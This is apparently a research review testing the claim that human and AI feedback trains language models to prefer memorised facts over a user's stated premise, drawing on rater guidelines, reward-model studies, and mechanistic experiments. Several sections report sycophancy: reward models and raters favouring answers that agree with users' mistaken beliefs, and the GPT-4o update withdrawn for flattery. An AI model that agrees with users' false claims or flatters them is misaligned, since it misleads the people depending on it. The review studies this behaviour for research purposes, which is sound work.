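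Raters judged whether the evidence supported Sparrow's replies, and for factual questions it did 78% of the time. They also checked the replies against a list of separate rules. When people tried to make Sparrow break these rules, they succeeded 8% of the time. Neither figure measures how well the model follows a supposition.

Sparrow's training rewards factual accuracy by encouraging the model to use its context, since the search results are part of the prompt. If a result contradicted something the model had memorised, a rater checking the evidence would presumably favour an answer that followed the result. Sparrow is therefore a poor example of training that rewards reliance on memory. A counterfactual premise complicates this, because the prompt then contains both the user's supposition and a page that contradicts it.

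### The Eiffel Tower question under each set of instructions

The Paris question shows how much depends on the wording of the instructions. Suppose a judge has three responses to "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The context answer is "Italy", the memory answer is "France", and the third response is a refusal: "It's impossible to know what would be different if Paris were in Italy."

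| Study | What judges had to prefer | Response they would probably favour |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | A summary that matches the post | Italy, if the post itself draws that conclusion |
| Ouyang and colleagues | In training, the response most helpful to the user | Italy, with some risk that a taste for humility favours the refusal |
| Bai and colleagues | The more helpful and honest response, as the rater understands it | Italy |
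| *Constitutional AI* | The less harmful response, with helpfulness left to human feedback | No clear choice on harm; Italy on helpfulness |
| *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* | Among other things, claims that retrieved evidence supports | Italy or France, depending on how the rater treats the premise |

The summarisation instructions penalise adding anything that isn't in the post, whether it comes from reasoning or from memory. If a post supposed that Paris was in Italy and never mentioned the Eiffel Tower, a summary that added either "so the Eiffel Tower would be in Italy" or "the Eiffel Tower is in France" would lose marks for accuracy.

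Raters should prefer "Italy" even under the stricter instructions from InstructGPT's final evaluation. The answer doesn't claim that the tower is really in Italy, so it isn't false information about the world. "France" correctly gives the tower's real location but doesn't answer the question. A rater who confused a supposition with a false belief might still prefer "France", particularly if the response also pointed out that Paris is in France.

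Sparrow is the only case where the instructions themselves could plausibly lead a careful rater to choose "France". A search for the tower's location would probably return a page placing it in Paris, France, which directly supports "France". The rater can see that the page also supports "Italy" only by taking from it just that the tower is in Paris and combining this with the user's premise. The model needs the same combination of contextual override and selective retrieval to answer the question, so a rater in a hurry could make the same mistake.

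These predictions are based on the instructions, and actual raters might choose differently. None of the five papers reports how its judges chose on a question like this one. Still, the memory answer is not the most likely winner under any of the instructions.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI now ask of their models

Developers have since described the behaviour they want in much more detail. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, which the speaker puts forward as true, but not to performative assertions, which both sides understand don't express the speaker's own view. Role-play that a user has set up and persuasive writing on request therefore don't count as lying.

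The constitution also allows answers within a framework that is clear from the context, such as an explanation of what a religious teaching means to its believers. An explicit supposition seems to fit this description, since "Italy" is an honest answer if everyone understands that it depends on the premise. But when someone sincerely asks about the real world and the evidence is clear, as it is for the shape of the Earth, Claude should state the facts plainly under the constitution, even if they are unwelcome.

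OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that the company has revised several times since 2024, makes a similar distinction. By default, models should not mislead users except in role-play that the user has requested. Under its guidance on sycophancy, the facts in an answer to an objective question should also not depend on how the user phrases the question.

A model that follows this guidance should still answer "Italy" when asked where the Eiffel Tower would be if Paris were in Italy, because the premise makes this a different question from where the tower is. But a model trained on many examples of users trying to talk it out of a fact could instead learn to give the same facts whatever the prompt contains. Although this would be an unintended effect of training, it is a more plausible explanation of the behaviour that Yamin and colleagues describe than anything in the instructions from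 2020 to 2022.

Both documents make it hard to argue that these companies deliberately train their models to reject suppositions, so if training has that effect, it is probably unintended. But neither document is evidence of what training achieves. OpenAI had already published the Model Spec when it released GPT-5, yet GPT-5 did badly on the contradicting premises that Yamin and colleagues gave it.

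### How far the citations support the claim

Yamin and colleagues are right that some of this feedback concerned facts. Ouyang and colleagues had raters watch for false statements, and both InstructGPT and Anthropic's larger models became more truthful on TruthfulQA. These papers support the narrower claim that feedback tends to reward true answers to plain factual questions reasonably well.

The claim is about memorised facts, but raters can't see what a model has memorised. They can compare a response with a supplied text or with what they know about the world. Where the studies gave explicit rules for using a supplied text, as they did for summaries, the rules favoured the text. The citations therefore don't show that feedback rewards memorised facts in a knowledge conflict, let alone that it does so "explicitly".

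The evidence that feedback discourages speculation is somewhat better. Stiennon and colleagues instructed raters to penalise unsupported additions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that rewarding humility had made their model hedge too much. But both cases concern guesses about missing information or uncertain outcomes. The same feedback rewarded stories and allowed invented contexts, so it did not discourage every departure from fact. None of the five papers shows that raters disliked a conclusion drawn from a premise the user had asked the model to accept.

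Instructions to raters are also an imperfect guide to what a reward model learns. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters for concise summaries, but the resulting reward model was still biased towards longer ones. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the new version only about two thirds of the time, compared with about three quarters for human raters. Raters could similarly have favoured "France" without being told to, and a reward model could have exaggerated that preference. Checking this would require the raters' judgements or the reward models' scores for competing answers.

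## What raters and reward models prefer

Several groups have studied raters' judgements and reward models' scores, mostly to find out why assistants flatter users or sound too confident. The pairs of responses they used rarely compare an answer based on the context with one based on the model's memory. But they show what else feedback rewards, and some of it pushes models in the opposite direction from the one Yamin and colleagues describe.

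### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, sampled 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

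P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is 1 if response A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much the feature matters, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a probability. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

Raters were more likely to choose a response if it agreed with the user's beliefs, and this was one of the features that best predicted their choices. They were also more likely to choose a truthful response, and the two preferences conflict when the user is wrong. Both effects were small, since no feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points when the others were equal.

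Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that ostriches bury their heads in the sand. In each prompt, the user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers wrote or generated three responses: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive text that agrees with the user. They scored these with the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The agreeing text scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than the explained correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers, who could not look anything up, also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably when the misconception was hard.

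The 95% figure is less dramatic than it looks. The agreeing response was the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest out of 4,096 drafts, and it was compared with a correction that gave no detail. The reward model being tested may have favoured the agreeing response more for its detail than for its agreement with a false claim.

The 45% is also hard to interpret because of how the researchers graded difficulty. They asked Claude 2 how likely each misconception was to be true, so the hardest ones are those Claude 2 tended to accept, such as the claim that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. If the reward model had picked up the same errors in pretraining, its high scores for the agreeing text would reward consistency with memorised "facts", much as Yamin and colleagues claim. The experiment can't distinguish this from a reward for agreeing with the user.

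Optimizing against a reward model can also have different effects depending on the method. In one test, a version of Claude 1.3 wrote up to 32 responses to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. This reduced the model's tendency to adopt users' wrong answers and to repeat their mistakes about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning with the same reward model, the model repeated the poetry mistakes more often and slanted its feedback on arguments more towards the user's opinion. It was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages probably contributed.

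### Newer evidence on sycophancy

A preference for agreement is hard to interpret because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI grader assess both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it, across three sets of human preference data. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on competing models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets.

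For valid factual claims, the gap in favour of agreement was about 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, so raters were partly rewarding agreement with people who were right. Results for invalid claims varied much more. On moral and interpersonal questions, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable response. These preferences seem to depend heavily on who the raters are and what they think their job is.

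An AI judge's written criteria can also encourage agreement, which matters for constitutional training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic responses. They then trained a small Llama model with criteria that either emphasised or suppressed these values. Emphasising them increased inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it, so the result doesn't show that criteria usually have this effect, only that they can.

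Even where preference data favours agreement, it may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models (SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B) at each stage of training. On three sycophancy benchmarks, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models were already about as sycophantic after instruction tuning as they were at the end of training.

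Scores on two of these benchmarks moved in opposite directions between the base and final models. One benchmark measures how often a user's objections make a model abandon a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question. This rate fell from 65.9% to 42.6% for SmolLM3, from 78.4% to 67.9% for OLMo 3 and from 59.0% to 45.7% for Tülu 3. The other measures how often a model agrees with users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language-technology research. Agreement rose from just over 71% to more than 91% for all three models.

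Post-training apparently made these models more likely to go along with a user's opinions but less likely to give way on facts. Yamin and colleagues would predict the direction of the second change, but it is an improvement rather than the failure they describe, because a good assistant should resist a user's mistaken objections. Base models are also awkward to test in conversation, and models have to work out many of the mathematical answers rather than recall them.

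### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update's automated test results had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the company's standard pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

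This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, without published figures. Most of the behaviour it describes, such as fuelling a user's anger or encouraging impulsive decisions, was emotional and had little to do with facts. But it shows that a single developer's reward signals can conflict. Users' ratings pushed towards agreement while the primary signal pushed against it, so the result depended on how heavily each was weighted.

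OpenAI also lists correctness among the factors it considers when choosing reward signals. This lends some support to Yamin and colleagues' assumption that commercial models are trained for factual accuracy. How such training affects answers to the Paris question depends on what counts as correct. A grader that checks only whether the Eiffel Tower is actually in the named country would reward "France", but one that considers the whole question would reward "Italy".

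### Mistaken beliefs and suppositions

Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure Paris is in Italy. Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" A rater who likes agreement will choose "Italy", the context answer. When users state mistaken beliefs, such ratings would lead preference training to raise context reliance, whereas Yamin and colleagues expect preference training to lower it.

It has little bearing on the original Paris question, because the user there states no belief about where Paris is, so the model can't flatter them by answering "Italy" or correct them by answering "France".

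A model might still apply what it learned from mistaken beliefs to suppositions. If raters rewarded agreement, it might follow any false statement in a prompt more readily, including a supposition. If they rewarded correction, as they often did when it came with an explanation, the model might learn to correct suppositions too. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the rollback, lists changes to its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. But we can't tell from pairs that contain only mistaken beliefs whether such training also affects how a model handles suppositions.

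### Hedges and confident wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model scored hedged answers below plain and emphatic ones, although the claim that feedback discourages speculation might lead one to expect reward models to favour caution. The model, an open one from the OpenAssistant project, scored replies to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" The replies were only opening phrases, such as "I think it's", so none could be right or wrong. Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

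The researchers also examined datasets behind this reward model, including preference data from OpenAI's summarisation work and Anthropic's assistant. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so although raters disliked hedging, they did not particularly like displays of certainty.

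The bias persists in more recent reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested favoured direct wrong answers over hedged ones. The models' accuracy at identifying the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when that answer contained a hedge.

Feedback like this rewards a model for guessing when it doesn't know, as long as it doesn't hedge. So if speculation means unsupported guessing, these scores contradict the claim, although InstructGPT's raters had instructions to reward humility.

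For the Paris question, "Italy" and "France" are equally direct, so a penalty for hedging favours neither. The penalty might matter for longer answers, such as "On that assumption, the tower would presumably be in Italy", where the wording resembles a hedge even though the speaker has no doubt about the conclusion. If reward models penalise conditional wording as they penalise "I think", they could make models less likely to reason openly from a premise. This would look like a dislike of speculation, but the penalty for hedging would be enough to explain it.

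Confident wording also hides mistakes from raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to write either cautiously or assertively, asked crowd-workers to mark errors in the outputs, and checked a subset themselves. They counted two kinds of error that correspond closely to memory and context: false statements about the world, whatever the request said, and statements that misrepresent information in the request.

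| Instruction to the model | False about the world: crowd-workers | False about the world: authors | Inconsistent with the request: crowd-workers | Inconsistent with the request: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowd-workers were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but they missed most of the errors in assertive outputs, so they can't reward factual accuracy very precisely. They would presumably catch an error about the location of Paris more often than one about a detail in a product description. But they missed departures from the request at a similar rate, so poor checking doesn't clearly favour either source.

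In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues had other raters give each output an overall score from 1 to 5 and calculated how much each kind of error lowered it. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while false statements and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less. If these raters are typical, answering the Paris question with "It's impossible to know what would be different" would lower the score a lot. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that feedback teaches models to avoid hypotheticals.

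### Familiar text

A preference for familiar text seems closer to a preference for memorised facts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, report that raters systematically favour familiar text. They call this typicality bias and see it as an important reason why post-trained models give less varied responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises their finding as a tendency for raters to favour responses to which base models assign a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

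Whether this would favour "France" depends on how raters take account of the prompt. After "If Paris were located in Italy", a base model may well give "Italy" the higher probability. A simple calculation shows what training would then do. Suppose "Italy" and "France" earn the same reward except for a bonus of α log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the starting model gives the answer after reading the whole prompt. Suppose also that training has the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, with strength β. The best possible policy under these conditions satisfies

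new odds of "Italy" against "France" = (old odds)^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, training squares the odds. A model with a context reliance of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, which become 2.25, so its context reliance rises to 0.69. A model that starts at 0.40 falls to 0.31. The bonus strengthens whichever tendency the model already had, so it lowers context reliance only if the starting model relied more on memory than on context.

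Raters may not react this way. A tired rater who only skims the question might choose "The Eiffel Tower is in France" because the sentence is familiar. In that case, typicality bias would favour memorised facts regardless of the premise. This seems quite possible, but comparisons between equally correct responses can't establish it, because in a knowledge conflict the rater first has to decide what "correct" means.

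### Judging an answer against supplied text

Assistants that answer from retrieved documents need judges that can tell whether an answer follows the text. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024) tests 45 reward models on 1,485 pairs of responses from this setting. The best model chose the better response in 78.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This overall accuracy doesn't measure whether the wrong choices favoured stored knowledge over the retrieved text.

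AI judges have similar trouble detecting claims that a supplied text doesn't support. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the best judge reached a balanced accuracy of 84%, which is the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful answers. It missed unsupported claims more often than it raised false alarms. The human annotators whose labels it had to match also disagreed in some cases. A judge like this might fail to penalize a model for adding a fact from memory, which is a weaker effect than rewarding the model for it.

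The written instructions for such judges usually favour the context. Under a prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025), an answer is unfaithful if it clearly contradicts the context, or if it goes beyond the context when the task requires an answer from it. Otherwise the model may use its own knowledge. This is close to what the Paris question requires, because the answer "France" contradicts the premise, but the model may still use its knowledge that the tower is in Paris.

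AI judges may not follow such instructions, however. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reviews evidence that they may not take in new information from their prompts. In one study it cites, the best judges did better without any task instructions or scoring criteria. The paper is about safety judgements, so it offers no direct evidence about facts. Still, a judge that relies too much on what it has already learned could prefer "France" for the same reason that a commercial model answers "France". Training on its judgements would then pass the error on to the new model. Feedback seems more likely to reward memorised facts in this way than through a deliberate preference among human raters, and Yamin and colleagues mention AI feedback as well as human feedback.

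### The comparison that would test the claim

These benchmarks concern retrieved documents, faithfulness and safety rules, and none of them isolates an explicit supposition. The missing pair is simple. Give a judge the Paris question and two one-word responses, "Italy" and "France". They have the same length and tone, so a preference for detail or a dislike of hedging can't explain the choice. For a reward model that gives response *y* to prompt *x* the score *r*(*x*, *y*), the quantity of interest is the margin

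*m*(*x*) = *r*(*x*, "Italy") − *r*(*x*, "France")

A single margin could still be misleading, because a reward model might score a response higher for containing the word "Italy" for some unrelated reason. Scoring the same responses under three other prompts would help rule this out.

| Prompt | Better response | Desired margin |
|---|---|---|
| If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Italy | Positive |
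| In which country does the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | Negative |
| I'm sure Paris is in Italy. In which country does the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | Negative |
| If New York were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | Negative |

Negative margins on all four prompts would be good evidence that feedback rewards memorised facts even when the user has asked for something else. If the margin is positive whenever the prompt mentions Italy, the reward model favours copying. If the margin is negative for the Paris supposition but much closer to zero than for the plain question, that would mean the premise affects the reward model's scores, but not enough to change which answer scores higher.

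To test the claim about speculation, researchers need to compare "Italy" with a third response, such as "It's impossible to know". Adding a fuller answer, "Paris is really in France, but on your assumption the tower would be in Italy", would show whether judges favor a reminder of the truth alongside the context answer. The test should cover several hundred facts that the reward model has demonstrably learned, and include questions whose context answer doesn't appear in the prompt.

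Human raters should judge the same pairs. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it could score "France" highly because of facts it learned in pretraining, even if every rater had chosen "Italy".

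## Base and post-trained models compared on false statements in the prompt

Two papers from September 2026 measured how post-training changes models' behavior, which raters' preferences alone don't show. Both gave the same false statements, from the same dataset, to base models and their post-trained versions. Pandere and colleagues found that all three of their models became much more likely to answer from memory after post-training. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller found the same for one line of models but the opposite for another.

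The dataset is ParaConflict, which Li, Chen and Tong presented in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025). Its 2,146 facts cover national capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, books' authors, and companies' founders and headquarters. Each fact comes with a false alternative, written as both a short statement and a coherent passage.

### Terse statements and coherent passages

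Pandere and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned releases of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. Their terse prompts consist of a false sentence followed by the start of the same sentence for the model to finish, as in "The official language of Afghanistan is French. The official language of Afghanistan is". "French" is the context answer and "Persian" the memory answer.

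The coherent prompts add details that support the false statement. In one, Tokyo is the capital of Russia, the Russian government's website lists it as the capital, and the city has the royal palace and the seat of government. The prompt ends with a question about the capital of Russia.

| Model | Terse, base | Terse, post-trained | Coherent, base | Coherent, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
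| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

The figures measure context reliance. If Llama were given 1,000 terse prompts and every answer matched either the prompt or memory, the base model would give 675 answers from the prompt and 325 from memory, while the post-trained model would give 263 and 737. That is a net shift of 412 answers from the prompt to memory, about three in five of those the base model took from the prompt. With coherent passages, answers from the prompt would fall only from 983 to 954.

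Some answers match neither the context nor the model's memory, and post-training made these more common. In Gemma, the only model with a published count, they rose from none to 48 of 870. Base Gemma therefore gave about 757 context answers and 113 memory answers to the terse prompts. After post-training, it gave a little over 300 context answers and at least 500 memory answers, though the exact split depends on whether the ratio leaves out the 48. Those 48 account for only about a tenth of the drop in context answers, so most of the drop is a shift towards memory.

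A second measurement supports this for the other models too. The researchers compared only the probabilities that each model assigned to the two answers, which excludes any third answer. Context reliance measured this way was always within 2.6 percentage points of the original figure.

These results are mostly about sport. The researchers kept only facts whose true and false answers are each a single token for the model, because their analysis of the model's internals required it. This removed all the facts about authors and company founders. Of the 764 prompts left for Llama and Qwen, 532 are about which sport an athlete plays and only 20 are about capitals. A model's memory of a minor athlete's sport may well be weaker than its memory of a capital, so the size of the shift may differ for other facts.

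### The attention heads behind the choice

Pandere and colleagues also looked inside the models. A transformer processes text in layers, each with several attention heads. An attention head is a small component that picks out some earlier tokens and passes information from them to the current position.

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that give a false capital for a country and then ask for the capital. In the later layers of GPT-2 XL, they found attention heads that recall the stored answer, which they called memory heads, and others that retrieve the answer in the prompt, which they called context heads. Across eight models, switching off context heads could raise the average share of memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and switching off memory heads could raise the average share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

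The labels are not entirely fixed, because influential heads often contribute to both answers, and the balance depends on the prompt. Li and colleagues took the four heads in Gemma-2b that most affected context answers to terse statements, and found that two of them had the opposite effect with coherent passages.

Pandere and colleagues tested two ways post-training could make a model favour memory. It could make the choice depend on a largely new set of heads, which they call rewiring, or it could change how strongly the existing heads act, which they call gating.

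They first scored every head by how much a small change in its output changes *L*, the logit of the context answer minus the logit of the memory answer. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. This gives separate rankings of heads for the base and post-trained models.

To compare the rankings, they measured the overlap between the top heads in each. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of heads, the overlap is

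*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

On terse prompts, the base and post-trained lists shared eight of ten heads in Llama (*J* = 8/12 = 0.67) and nine of ten in Qwen and Gemma (*J* = 9/11 = 0.82), where *J* is the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads across both lists. Two lists drawn at random would usually share none. The researchers had decided in advance that an overlap above 0.6 would count as high and one below 0.3 as low.

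The connections between components overlapped less. For the 50 most important connections, *J* was 0.61 in Llama, 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen. The overlap also depends on how many connections are included. *J* reaches 0.67 in all three models for the top ten connections, but does not exceed 0.47 in any of them for the top 1,000. The evidence for gating is therefore stronger for the heads than for the connections between them.

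They then checked whether heads had changed roles. For each head they calculated

*S* = (*c* − *m*) / (|*c*| + |*m*|)

where *c* is the head's pull towards the context answer and *m* its pull towards the memory answer. A pure context head has *S* = 1 and a pure memory head has *S* = −1. Only two or three heads in each family switched roles after post-training.

The evidence so far is correlational, so the researchers also intervened on the heads and measured context reliance again. In the test below, they replaced the outputs of a model's five strongest context heads with their average values, which removes what those heads contribute on a particular prompt.

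| Model | Original context reliance | Change after suppressing five context heads | Share of context reliance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.675 | −0.31 | 46% |
| Llama, post-trained | 0.263 | −0.10 | 38% |
| Qwen, base | 0.645 | −0.41 | 64% |
| Qwen, post-trained | 0.220 | −0.12 | 55% |
| Gemma, base | 0.870 | −0.83 | 95% |
| Gemma, post-trained | 0.369 | −0.34 | 92% |

Suppressing five random heads from the same part of the network changed almost nothing on average. Suppressing the memory heads had the expected opposite effect, though a smaller one, raising context reliance by 0.04 to 0.25. The drops were much smaller in absolute terms in the post-trained models, which had less context reliance to lose. As a share of the original, the losses before and after post-training were fairly close, as one would expect if much the same heads still produce context reliance.

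Pandere and colleagues conclude from this that post-training adjusts existing heads and does not build a new mechanism. That seems right for these models, although it isn't very surprising, because post-training starts from the base model's weights.

The experiments do not quite show that changes in these heads caused the shift towards memory. The average change in *S* was tiny, and in one family it was very slightly towards context, even though context reliance fell by more than 40 points in all three families. A more direct test would be to copy these heads' outputs from the post-trained model into the base model and check whether the base model starts to answer from memory. The paper leaves such experiments for future work.

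The analysis shows that post-trained models keep the mechanisms for following a false statement, and their high scores on coherent passages suggest the same. It doesn't show whether feedback is the reason they use those mechanisms less often, since training on example responses and training on rewards from raters could each have this effect.

### Thirty-one models and six kinds of fact

Fouilhé and colleagues set out to repeat an experiment from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks in a question-and-answer format what the capital of Poland is. The original paper used only Pythia and GPT-2 models, all base models. The new paper adds Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral-3, for a total of 31 models, and extends the test to the other five kinds of fact in ParaConflict.

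Five of the eleven comparisons between base and post-trained models use Qwen3, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The other six compare the Base version of Mistral's Ministral-3 with the Instruct and Reasoning versions at 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of all terse prompts that received the memory answer. A positive number means more memory answers after post-training.

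| Kind of fact | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Athletes' sports | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Book authors | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Company headquarters | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
| Company founders | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| Average | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

The two Ministral-3 columns are perhaps the most informative result in either paper. Instruct and Reasoning share a developer, base models and prompts, yet their averages differ by 26 points, so post-training doesn't have the same effect under every recipe. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the test let each model write only ten tokens. Reasoning models normally work through a problem at length before answering, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test these models under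 the conditions they were designed for.

The averages also combine very different results from different model sizes. On book authors, post-training reduced the share of answers from memory by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 but increased it by 7.2 points in the 14-billion-parameter version. In Ministral-3 Instruct, the share rose by 61.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and fell by 3.4 points in the smallest.

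Memory answers can fall without context answers rising. Post-training cut the smallest Qwen3 model's memory answers by 12.2 points on average, but its context answers also fell, from 89% to 76%, so it must have given many more answers that matched neither source. Averaged over the five sizes, Qwen3's context answers rose by about 7 points, less than the 12.7-point fall in memory answers, though the comparison is rough because the two averages weight the kinds of fact differently. For Ministral-3 Instruct, the two changes were much closer in size, with context answers falling by about 24 points and memory answers rising by 21.

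Coherent passages raised the share of context answers in all 31 models. In Qwen3 they also left little difference between base and post-trained models, much as Pandere and colleagues found. Ministral-3 Instruct is an exception:

| Ministral-3 model | Terse, Base | Terse, Instruct | Coherent, Base | Coherent, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 79% | 67% | 97% | 71% |
| 8 billion parameters | 76% | 44% | 97% | 76% |
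| 14 billion parameters | 73% | 44% | 97% | 75% |

Here a gap of more than 20 points remains even when the prompt contains support for the falsehood. The figures are shares of all prompts, so some of the missing answers could be objections or preambles that gave neither name within ten tokens. Still, the effect of post-training persists in at least one model family despite a fluent supporting passage.

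### How much the wording matters

*Memory vs. Context?* reports that the phrasing of the question can change a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points. An appendix gives this as the largest swing across all 31 models, found in the post-trained Qwen3-14B. The abstract's maximum of 80 points is too low for the full set. It may be left over from an earlier test on Pythia alone, for which the same appendix reports swings of at least 80 points.

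All the prompts in this test make the same kind of false statement about a capital, and only the words after it change. Qwen3-14B gave the memory answer 0.0% of the time when a question followed, 71.0% when the prompt ended with just "The capital of [country] is", and 95.0% when "Of course" came before those words.

Some of this behavior may come from a sensible reading of the prompt. A question straight after a statement looks like a comprehension exercise, where the expected answer is in the text. "Of course" usually introduces something everyone knows, so a reader might take it as the start of a correction. If so, the wording changes the task, and a comparison of base and post-trained models that uses only one wording may mostly measure how post-training changed the model's response to that wording.

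With the question format, post-training cut Qwen3-14B's memory answers about capitals from roughly 27.5% to 1.3%, but the post-trained model still relied on memory most of the time when the prompt ended with the bare continuation. Results from the question format alone would therefore wrongly suggest that it had almost stopped using its memory. Base models already showed this sensitivity to prompt format, with swings of 91.5 points in Qwen3-Base-8B and 89.8 in Pythia-12B.

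Pandere and colleagues argue that post-trained models respond differently to terse and coherent prompts because they reject a bare claim but accept one supported by evidence. The prompts' wording also complicates this explanation. The coherent prompts repeat the false answer three to five times and end in a question-and-answer format, while the terse prompts end in a bare continuation.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that repetition alone can have a large effect. When the prompt stated the false capital twice, with no supporting evidence, Pythia models of every size gave between 85% and 97% context answers. The extra length is a less likely explanation, because adding unrelated text had mixed effects. About 128 tokens of text on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised context answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but lowered them in many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models.

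Post-trained models may not be responding to the quality of the evidence. The question format or repetition of the wrong answer might produce the same results. A prompt that repeated the bare falsehood four times and ended with the terse wording would help separate these explanations without new data.

### Why the results disagree

Model generation is a strong candidate explanation for the differing results. Pandere and colleagues found that post-training shifted Qwen-2.5 towards relying on memory, while Fouilhé and colleagues found that it mostly shifted Qwen3 away from doing so. Two other papers suggest that this difference between generations is real.

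Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models in three sizes using *CUB*, a benchmark of how models use supplied text. When given single false sentences, the instruction-tuned models gave the context answer less often (rank correlation −0.36). Du and colleagues also found that post-trained models generally followed the falsehoods no more than base models did, and often less. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which followed them 18.1% more after post-training. In the terse test by Fouilhé and colleagues, the same model's context answers rose from 39% to 71%. The two experiments scored answers quite differently, so the increase they both found in Qwen3-8B is unlikely to be an artifact of either method.

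The prompt template could account for much of the rest. Pandere and colleagues ended their terse prompts with text for the model to continue, whereas the main world-capitals experiment ended with a question. Switching between these endings changed Qwen3-14B's result by 71 points. But the template can't explain why Ministral-3 Instruct and Qwen3 moved in opposite directions on the same capitals.

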